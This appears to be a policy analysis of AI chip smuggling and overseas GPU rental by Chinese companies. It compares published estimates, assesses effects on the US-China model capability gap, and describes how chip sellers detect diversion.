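| Rental, H100e | Smuggling, H100e | Ratio | Chance that rental was larger |
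|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 1.03 million | ChinaTalk, 452,000 | 2.3 | About 90% |
| ChinaTalk, 1.03 million | Epoch AI, 660,000 | 1.6 | About 75% |
| King's low figure, 670,000 | ChinaTalk, 452,000 | 1.5 | About 70% |
| King's low figure, 670,000 | Epoch AI, 660,000 | 1.0 | About 50% |

Rental is at least as large as smuggling in every row, but the intervals overlap a lot. ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling reaches 1.3 million, well above its median for rental, and Epoch AI's reaches 1.6 million.

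The last row probably understates rental relative to smuggling. King's 670,000 includes only rentals that reporters or companies have made public, whereas Epoch AI more than doubled the total of its alleged smuggling cases to allow for undiscovered ones. Known cases alone total 670,000 for rental and 282,000 for smuggling. However, companies can announce a rental deal years before the chips arrive, while prosecutors and reporters mostly describe chips that smugglers have already moved.

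#### Planned clusters and running ones

Nobody has published a count of how many of the rented chips were running. In the known deals, planned chips outnumber running ones by more than six to one. One projection was that ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia would eventually reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s, or some 600,000 H100e. If an estimate of rental includes that cluster at full size, most of the total depends on whether Oracle has finished building it.

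Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian data center market could exceed $30 billion by 2030, with much of the new computing power going to Chinese customers.

If ChinaTalk's figure of one million includes planned clusters, at least 64% of it would have to be running for rental to match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, or 44% to match ChinaTalk's own. Some smuggled chips are also idle, because dealers have not sold them or they have broken down, but their owners already have them.

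#### Owned chips and rented time

A buyer can use a smuggled chip for as long as it works, but a rental lasts only as long as the contract and the law allow. By the end of 2025, a buyer who received 1,000 smuggled H100s at the start of 2024 had had two years' use of them, while a customer who began renting the same number in October 2025 had had three months. A count at the end of 2025 would include 1,000 H100e for each, although the smuggled chips could have done eight times as much work.

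The difference favours smuggling in retrospect because rental grew only recently. It could matter even more if the November 2026 rule ends many rental contracts, since the smuggled chips will still be in China.

#### Different dates

ChinaTalk's estimate of rental includes deals up to spring 2026, but its estimate of smuggling stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of about 312,000 H100e a year, another three months would add 78,000 and lower the ratio of rental to smuggling from 2.3 to 1.9. King's floor for rental dates from May 2026 and Epoch AI's median for smuggling from the end of 2025, so matching their dates would also lower the ratio slightly.

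#### Chips that both counts may include

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes 50,000 of the 136,000 or more GPUs that Megaspeed imported, because Nvidia could not find those 50,000 at first. Megaspeed also rented GPUs in Malaysia to Alibaba. If ChinaTalk based its range for Alibaba on everything Megaspeed had bought, the same chips could be in both ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's.

If the missing GPUs were found in Malaysian warehouses, the estimate of smuggling would fall by perhaps 180,000 H100e, because Epoch AI also inferred undetected smuggling from them.

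"Rented" and "smuggled" can also describe the same chip. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, got them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the chips Moonshot rents belong in the smuggling total.

ChinaTalk's estimate of a million chips may also include some that Chinese companies own rather than rent, because it covers remote access in general, including clusters those companies have built abroad. For example, it could count GPUs that a Chinese group owns in Malaysia through a subsidiary. One unnamed source told Reuters that such subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips. If ChinaTalk included those, Chinese firms could be renting far fewer than a million.

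### A much higher figure for smuggling

The main evidence against rental being larger than smuggling comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

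Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts at one kilowatt per GPU. The Supermicro case gives a different ratio. Grunewald writes that the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 GPUs, or 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to 1.2 million GPUs, or 2.1 million H100e. This upper bound in H100e is twice ChinaTalk's median for rental and above the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling.

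Part of the gap exists because SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026. The rest is hard to judge without the firm's data, which it sells to subscribers. One of its main observations is that factories have shipped far more GPUs than data centers outside China have reported installing. But a GPU missing from those reports isn't necessarily in China. It could be in a Malaysian data center whose operator prefers not to disclose its Chinese tenants, which would be evidence of more rental. The world had about 20 million H100e, so failing to count just 5% of the chips outside China would make it look as if nearly a million H100e had been smuggled.

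SemiAnalysis has also published some of its trade data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which compares Taiwan's exports with China's imports. Taiwan records the first country a server goes to, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

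Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may export. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is far more than most ordinary servers cost and about the price of one with eight recent GPUs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, not counting chips that stayed in Southeast Asia to be rented out. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with a total of 220,000 GPUs.

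That is somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025, so the published trade data are consistent with a market that stayed about the same size. They can be explained without the much higher total implied by 1.5 gigawatts. However, Nanos and colleagues think even more chips reach China from the United States, and these figures would largely miss those chips.

The odds are perhaps two to one in favor of rental having been the larger route by spring 2026. They would be higher on the earlier table's estimates alone, but SemiAnalysis's figure deserves some weight even though outsiders cannot check it. For chips that were running at the end of 2025, the odds are close to even.

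### What China may acquire in 2026

One forecast for 2026 had China acquiring the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s during the year, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000, not counting rented chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval from 375,000 to 1.5 million. The information since then gives a rough idea of where the computing power is coming from:

| Source | Evidence for 2026 | Approximate H100e |
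|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | About 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November | 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | At least $11 billion of suspicious server trade | Up to 500,000 or so |
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei expected to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | No published total |
| Rented chips | About 149,000 in known deals, mostly not yet running | 210,000 to 360,000 |

The range for rented chips is wide because nobody has disclosed which chips Tencent would get from Oracle. The 100,000 chips equal 100,000 H100e if they are H100s, or about 250,000 H100e if they are Blackwells.

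If smuggling brought in about 500,000 H100e, subtracting that and legal imports from the forecast's total of 800,000 leaves only about 260,000 for Chinese-made chips. Either the forecast was too low, or the trade data include many servers without restricted GPUs. In the forecast, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds back Chinese production, which grows faster only in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI is less optimistic about those later years and thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

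Legal imports could change the total more suddenly than anything else. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in storage in Hong Kong, they would add 600,000 H100e, or three quarters of the forecast. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered China by November, less than a third of the number of GPUs Megaspeed alone had imported.

Demand may grow faster than supply from any of these sources. ChinaTalk's article on demand considers the work of running models growing by two, five or ten times during 2026, while training stays the same. By its method, China would need about 5 million, 11 million or 22 million H100e. Adding 800,000 to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million gives 3.6 million, which is 1.4 million short of the lowest figure. Chinese companies could close that gap by renting more chips, or by raising the share of their existing chips in use from 20% to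 28%.

### Which records would settle the question

The US government began collecting some of the missing information in summer 2026. After Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July and a White House official accused the company of using restricted chips, the enforcement arm of BIS started a review. According to The Next Web, which summarised a Bloomberg report, officials were making one list of countries with black markets that supplied China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely.

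A list of countries does not show how many chips each one has. BIS has not published the results, and it gave no figure for remote access when it announced its rule on the subject in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Officials may have a classified estimate of the rental market's size.

Cloud providers have the most useful records. They know how many GPU-hours each customer has bought and when each cluster began operating, so investigators could use their accounts to distinguish running chips from planned ones. Investigators would still have to trace the owners of the shell companies that sign many of the contracts. For this reason, ChinaTalk argues that the government should require providers to identify their customers, even if it still allows them to rent to Chinese companies.

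The equivalent for smuggling would be to compare Nvidia's and the server makers' sales records with physical inspections. If investigators matched serial numbers to the machines in each data center, they could tell a missing GPU from one that an operator had not reported. This would show how much of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts is smuggling rather than unreported rental.

The November rule may produce some of these records. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for their advanced chips, and exporters must report some sales in Southeast Asia that remain exempt. But providers now have less reason to be open about Chinese customers, who can create a licensing problem. Any new records will also cover only the market under the rule, so it may be too late to find out how large rental was at its peak.

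## How much smuggled compute would matter?

Current estimates show that smuggled GPUs supply a large share of China's computing power. They could also give one laboratory enough chips in one place to train a leading model, but nobody has shown that a smuggled cluster of that size exists. Smuggling could also narrow the gap between Chinese and American models, but measurements of that gap are too rough to isolate its effect.

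### The share of China's computing power

Smuggled chips make up 16% to 37% of China's AI computing power, depending on the estimate and whether rented chips count. Even the low figure is about as much as China has imported legally.

Smuggled chips probably have a larger role in training than these percentages suggest. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips and save their Nvidia GPUs for large training runs, partly because of Huawei's programming tools, which developers say crash and are poorly documented. The Ascend chips are also slower in practice than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e, but DeepSeek's researchers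 found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100.

China's H20s are also better at running models than at training them. Excluding H20s, ChinaTalk counts legal Nvidia imports worth 217,000 H100e, made up of A100s, H800s and A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market). The 452,000 smuggled H100e would then be about two thirds of the Nvidia computing power in China that is well suited to training. Adding a million rented H100e lowers the share to just over a quarter.

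### Enough chips in one place

A national total is weak evidence of whether any one developer can train a leading model, because a training run needs its chips close together. According to the forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, those chips could train about six models at once on the scale of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. That implies a cluster of roughly 53,000 B300s, or 133,000 H100e, for each model.

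The requirement has risen since then. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the largest data center operating in December 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. American companies were already building larger ones. McGuire also writes that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If clusters grew that fast after Grok 4, a leading run in December 2026 would need about a million H100e. That is probably too high, because developers can also use more computing power by training for longer, so 275,000 to a million is a more reasonable range.

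The table shows how many clusters of each size all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would fill.

| Training run or cluster | Size, H100e | Clusters filled by 452,000 H100e (ChinaTalk) | Clusters filled by 660,000 H100e (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, about 25,000 A100s | 8,000 | 57 | 83 |
| A model on the scale of Grok 4 | 133,000 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Colossus, December 2025 | 275,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
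| Leading run in December 2026, high estimate | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first row is a threshold that Grunewald and Aird proposed in 2023. They argued that smuggling more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two newest generations would partly defeat the US controls. They called the number somewhat arbitrary, but OpenAI had reportedly used about that many chips for GPT-4, and they thought it could sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years. They gave a 20% chance that smuggling would pass 25,000 chips in 2025. Later estimates of smuggling that year are about nine to eleven times the threshold.

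But 25,000 chips would now provide a smaller share of the compute in a leading cluster. Even if all of them were B300s, they would provide about 63,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of a Grok-4-scale cluster and less than a quarter of Colossus. The threshold for how much smuggled compute would matter for leading models therefore has to rise with the size of American clusters, while the threshold for keeping a smaller laboratory in business can rise more slowly.

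#### Chips scattered among many buyers

If 50 organisations equally shared the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates, each would have about 13,000, or a tenth of what a Grok-4-scale model needs. The organisations could not easily pool their chips, because the servers would be in different buildings and many would be busy with other work. The broker known as Mike handled one of the largest reported sales, and it would take about 28 sales of that size to assemble the 133,000 H100e needed for a Grok-4-scale model. Another large order was for a maker of electrical appliances, which is unlikely to be training a model on that scale.

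Blablová and Rahman describe the same problem with Huawei's chips. The 400,000 Ascends that Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform a combined 10²⁸ operations a year. But dozens of developers, competing in what Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War", divide up the chips and use many of them to run finished models. The chips also run well below their rated speed in large clusters.

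However, buyers may be more scattered than users, because owners can rent smuggled servers to a laboratory inside China, as Moonshot's suppliers allegedly did. A few known cases are also each large enough to fill a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro front company bought servers worth about 141,000 H100e, slightly more than a Grok-4-scale model needs. If most of those servers had gone to one buyer, smuggling would have passed this test by 2025 standards, but no public evidence shows that they did.

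### What a few thousand chips can do for one laboratory

The best-known allegation about a leading laboratory involves far fewer chips. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had reportedly sent the servers to data centers in countries that could buy them, taken them apart and brought the pieces into China. According to The Decoder, the smugglers chose servers with eight chips because these were easier to move and maintain, and lied to customs about the contents.

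If "several thousand" means 4,000 B200s, DeepSeek got about 10,000 H100e. That is less than 0.4% of ChinaTalk's total for China. But DeepSeek had trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The smuggled chips would have had almost five times the computing power of that cluster, enough to repeat the run in under two weeks or to train a much larger model in the same time.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. For a company in that position, a few thousand Nvidia GPUs matter more than their share of the national total suggests. In a technical paper that December, DeepSeek again named computing power as its biggest constraint, according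 to McGuire.

Nvidia called the smuggling story "far-fetched" and said it follows up any tip it receives. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom data centers'" built to deceive it and its partners. This denial is narrow, because DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwells without anyone building a fake data center.

A senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation two months later. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its Inner Mongolia data center. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips and, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers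 including Nvidia sources say*, to say publicly that it had used Huawei chips.

The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, Deccan Herald reports, and the Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls" without addressing DeepSeek's hardware. Two separate reports make it likely that the company had some Blackwells in China, but the official may have relied on the same sources as The Information, and neither account includes documents or a chip count.

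### The gap between Chinese and American models

The model in question was apparently DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested it in April 2026 and estimated that it was still about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026).

CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts each model's ability into a score, where each additional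 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The two were close in mathematics, at 97% and 100% on one competition test, but far apart on a private software test, at 44% and 78%. The benchmarks DeepSeek selected suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were not public.

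The gap was smaller two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months, or four in cybersecurity.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in rankings by the AI evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up in frontier AI, in an essay summarised in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

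The government tests of K3 covered only cybersecurity, where it did much worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never wrote an attack that let it run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 did beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models were still improving.

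These results are hard to convert into a lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, and warned that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

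| Model | Released | Estimated gap | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI, five domains |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI, overall capabilities |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A couple of weeks | Flanders-China, on Fedasiuk's essay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | About 3 months | EconoTimes, on a separate index |

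The last row concerns K3's successor, which was trained further and has about the same number of parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). American companies had released stronger models by then. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said a future gap could be nine months, partly because of export controls.

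Official measurements may become rarer. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. The letter puts the gap at potentially three to six months.

#### Could smuggling change the gap measurably?

McGuire's growth rate gives a rough estimate of how much time smuggled chips could save a developer. If leading runs grow 4.2-fold a year, a developer that loses a share *s* of its computing power falls back by ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(4.2) years. Losing 16% would set it back about six weeks, losing 37% about four months, and losing half almost six months.

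These estimates are probably too high. Some of each year's progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power, and a lab with fewer chips can still use those methods. But labs also need chips to run the experiments that produce better methods.

An effect of six weeks to four months is small compared with the disagreement over K3, where estimates range from a couple of weeks to six months. CAISI's method is more precise. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months before April 2026, or about 58 a month, so the 28-point statistical error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress. If CAISI kept publishing comparable tests, it could in principle detect a change of a few months.

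The gap narrowed between V4 Pro and K3, but the change can't be attributed to smuggling because Moonshot may have had several kinds of help. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude, or training its own model on Claude's answers, and said it had access to Nvidia GB300s. Those chips could have been smuggled, rented abroad or both. If distillation contributed much, K3 is weaker evidence of how much chips helped, however Moonshot got them.

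### What smuggled and rented chips are good for

A developer with both options would use them for different things.

| | Smuggled into China | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Several thousand in the best-known allegation | Perhaps 15,000 running in the largest case with a chip count; larger ones planned |
| Chip generation | Up to the B300, mostly in eight-GPU servers | Up to the B300 and GB300, including whole racks |
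| Maintenance | No service from Nvidia | The operator's job |
| Price | Usually 1.5 to 2 times the original price, paid at once | An hourly rate, often under a contract of several years |
| Secrecy | Code and weights stay in China, but the chips must stay hidden | The operator has records of its customer |
| Data rules | Chinese user data can stay in China | Sending such data abroad may need official approval |
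| Risk of being cut off | Low once the chips are running | High if the law or the operator's policy changes |
| Military use | Easier to keep secret | Exposed to foreign operators and governments |

Smuggled and rented chips seem to be of similar generations, but the type of machine they come in also matters. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost like a single large one, which helps with very large models. A rack weighs over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is much harder to smuggle than an eight-GPU server. INF Tech could use 32 of these racks by renting them in Jakarta.

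Maintenance is a bigger problem for large clusters, since one failed GPU can interrupt a whole training run and a cluster of 50,000 GPUs has many more failures than one of 500. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that smuggled chips are usable in large clusters, but says it is still unclear how well engineers from outside Nvidia can repair them. Owners can keep spare servers, but have to buy them at black-market prices. DeepSeek's reported preference for eight-GPU servers suggests that buyers plan for failures.

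#### Price

Smuggled chips can be cheaper than rented ones for a developer that uses them long enough. The GPUs in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 each, including a share of the server. With the usual mark-up, a Chinese buyer would pay $47,000 to $62,000. Judging by Datasection's revenue, a Blackwell rents for about $2.65 per hour, so the purchase price would equal 2 to 2.7 years of continuous rent. The buyer would also have to pay for electricity, buildings and repairs, so breaking even would take longer.

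Over a five-year contract, the rent would total $116,000 per GPU, around twice the smuggled price. But the renter pays gradually and gets working machines, while the buyer pays a broker at the start and may have little recourse if customs officers seize the shipment. Small firms with one model to train therefore have good reason to rent, but a large laboratory that always needs more chips has more reason to buy.

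#### Secrecy and the risk of being cut off

A foreign operator can end a rental if its own government, its lender or Nvidia objects, and the customer then has to move its work at short notice. A smuggled chip in Inner Mongolia keeps working despite such objections. That could change for Blackwell and later chips, because Nvidia is developing a feature to track their location, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder.

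Military users have the most to gain from owning the hardware. A weapons laboratory would not want to put its code on a Malaysian company's servers, where the operator or a foreign intelligence service might copy it. It may also need very few chips. Grunewald and Aird pointed out that rogue states and other dangerous groups could sometimes build harmful systems with relatively few chips by adapting a model someone else had trained. Strong open models such as GLM-5.2 are now free to download, so anyone can skip the initial training, which is the most expensive step. None of the three tests captures this risk, since a few hundred GPUs would not show up in a national total, a leading training run or a benchmark.

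### Does distance rule out training on rented chips?

ChinaTalk is doubtful about large-scale training on rented chips because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel. If this doubt were justified, a million rented H100e would be much less useful than a million smuggled ones.

Engineers in Beijing can direct a training run in Johor with a hardly noticeable delay. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to go there and back, around 9,000 kilometres in a straight line. Real cables are longer, so a tenth of a second is a reasonable guess. The GPUs in a training run cannot wait that long for each other, but inside one building they exchange data in millionths of a second. The longer delay affects only the engineers' instructions.

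The reader who disputed ChinaTalk's claim added that latency should not stop most companies from running finished models abroad either. Doing so would add a tenth of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to generate. The reader considered data restrictions a bigger barrier, but these would mostly affect models trained on customers' messages or records, since a developer can collect public web pages from anywhere.

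Distance would make it hard to join GPUs in Malaysia and China into one cluster, mainly because the connection between them has limited capacity, and much less because of latency. After each training step, the two sites would have to exchange their changes to the model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is up to 5.6 terabytes. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take about 75 minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Some methods reduce the load by exchanging data less often or compressing it.

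A rented cluster, like a smuggled one, therefore has to be big enough by itself. If Tencent could use all 15,000 Blackwells at Datasection together, they would come to about 37,000 H100e, or 28% of a Grok-4-scale cluster. At the same 2.5 H100e per chip, ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s with Aolani would reach 68%. Only ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, projected at 600,000 H100e, would be in the range for a leading training run in late 2026, and only if Oracle builds most of it in one place.

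### Do the controls still work?

McGuire argues that US controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Huawei's production so low that, even on generous assumptions, it would make only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Blablová and Rahman also expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. They assumed smugglers had brought in only tens of thousands of GPUs, well below later estimates, but their argument rests mainly on China's difficulty making its own.

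Smuggled compute looks small compared with Nvidia's output. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, 80% of them Blackwells, or roughly 10 million H100e. The estimates of 312,000 and 480,000 smuggled H100e for that year are about 3% and 5% of that total. If the controls are meant to keep most of the world's computing power away from China, smuggling has not prevented that.

Smuggled compute looks much larger when compared with China's own chip production. McGuire's central assumption is that Huawei produced 400,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, worth about 307,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. Smugglers may therefore have added 1 to 1.5 times as much computing power as Huawei did that year, and in chips that developers prefer for training. The better export controls on chipmaking equipment work, the less Huawei can produce and the more useful each smuggled GPU is to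 a Chinese laboratory.

The argument that smuggling is a serious problem is therefore strongest for individual laboratories and military users. Smuggling would have to grow several times over to upset the overall balance between the two countries, which is where the argument that the controls work is strongest. McGuire warns that legal exports of three million H200s in a year could let four large Chinese companies each build a data center nearly three times as powerful as Colossus. Those chips would provide about six times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in 2025.

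## How well can Nvidia, server makers and distributors detect diversion?

Sellers can catch crude diversion, such as an order in the name of a company that knows nothing about it. They are much less likely to catch it when a real company buys the servers and helps send them to China, or when their own employees take part. Until late 2026, most of their checks relied on documents and occasional visits, which can show where a server is on a given day but not where it goes next.

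### What each company can see

| Company | What it usually knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its direct customers, the serial numbers of its GPUs, and the planned user of some large orders | Later resales, and who rents the GPUs |
| Server makers, such as Supermicro and Dell | The buyer, the delivery address, and any requests for repairs | Whether the servers stay at that address |
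| Large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow | The reseller, its credit record, and often the name of a final customer | Whether that customer is real and ordered the goods |
| Small resellers | The buyer, who paid, and where the goods went first | What the buyer does next |

Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to companies that build servers, so its sales records often stop a step or two before the GPUs reach a data center. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that he believed diversion happened after that point. The prosecutions so far are consistent with his account.

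Nvidia can check further down the supply chain when an order is big enough. The broker William's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment had been properly installed, according to a press account that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI still counts William's 2,400 GPUs as smuggled, so it evidently assumes the inspection did not stop the deal.

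The large distributors supply thousands of resellers. A reseller often has to name its final customer to get a manufacturer's discount on a big project, so the distributor may have the right name on file, but it has only the reseller's word for it. None of the three distributors in the table is a defendant in the American cases described earlier.

Small resellers know the most about the final buyer but have the least money to check them. In several cases, prosecutors accuse the reseller itself of smuggling, so companies further up the chain can't rely on its checks. EarthMade's suppliers, for example, would have seen an ordinary domestic sale, but not the payments EarthMade received from Malaysian shipping companies.

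### From the first order to the follow-up visit

A seller usually starts by checking the customer's registration, address, owners and line of business. This can expose a company like Janford Realtor, which had no obvious reason to buy supercomputers. It works less well against a new company with a plausible name and local directors, like the one a Chinese developer set up in Kuala Lumpur to rent GPUs. Being new isn't a reliable sign of diversion, because many honest cloud providers are new too.

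Next, the seller may ask for an **end-user certificate**, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. A smuggler can lie on it, as prosecutors say Tommy Shad English did with a Thai order. The certificate is more useful afterwards, as evidence in a fraud case like Singapore's.

**List screening** checks the names of the buyer, its owners and the shipping companies against government blacklists. It is cheap and software can do most of it, but it catches only companies the government already suspects. Megaspeed was added to a US blacklist in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), so a seller that screened it a month earlier would have found no match for its name.

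The seller should also look for **red flags**, meaning facts that don't fit the customer's story. Examples are payment from an unrelated company, delivery to a freight warehouse, or a buyer with no experience running data centers. In guidance from May 2025, BIS also told sellers to consider whether a data center has enough power, cooling and space for the equipment.

That last check would have been a strong test in the Supermicro case, because the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. A supplier could have asked for the front company's electricity contracts before delivering the second or third batch, and a company without enough power would have had trouble explaining where the servers were running.

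**Serial numbers** help detect diversion after shipment. If a seller records which machines went to which buyer, a server found in Shenzhen can be traced to its first customer, and an inspector in Malaysia can ask to see particular machines instead of counting boxes. But printed labels can be removed or copied, and owners of smuggled servers have good reason not to ask the manufacturer for repairs, which could expose the serial number.

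A **site inspection** can reveal that many servers are missing by checking a small random sample. If a share *m* of the delivered servers is missing and an inspector picks *n* at random from the delivery records, the chance that all *n* are in place is about (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A check of ten servers would therefore find none missing about 0.6% of the time if 40% were gone, the low end of what Grunewald and Fist assumed for cloud providers that divert chips, and about 90% of the time if 1% were gone.

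Large diversions should therefore be easy to find if the inspector chooses which servers to check and confirms that they work. The calculation no longer applies if the operator chooses which room to show. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because operators can otherwise prepare for them.

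**Follow-up** is the step sellers have most reason to neglect, because they have already been paid. But a single early inspection can miss diversion that happens later. The smugglers who allegedly supplied DeepSeek took the servers apart only after delivery to a permitted country, so an inspector who visited in the first week would have found nothing wrong.

Cost limits how often distributors make site visits. EarthMade's order of 27 servers was worth about $7.6 million. A distributor that kept 2% as profit would earn around $150,000 on it, and three visits to Southeast Asia would use up a fifth of that if each cost $10,000. On a single $280,000 server, the distributor would earn $5,600, less than the cost of one visit.

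### What the law expects a seller to know

Under US law, a company that sends a restricted GPU to China without the required licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. But selling a server inside the United States, or exporting it to a country where no licence is needed, is legal in itself. The seller generally breaks the rules only if it knows that the buyer will divert the server.

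Under the export regulations, **knowledge** includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted **wilfully**, which usually means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

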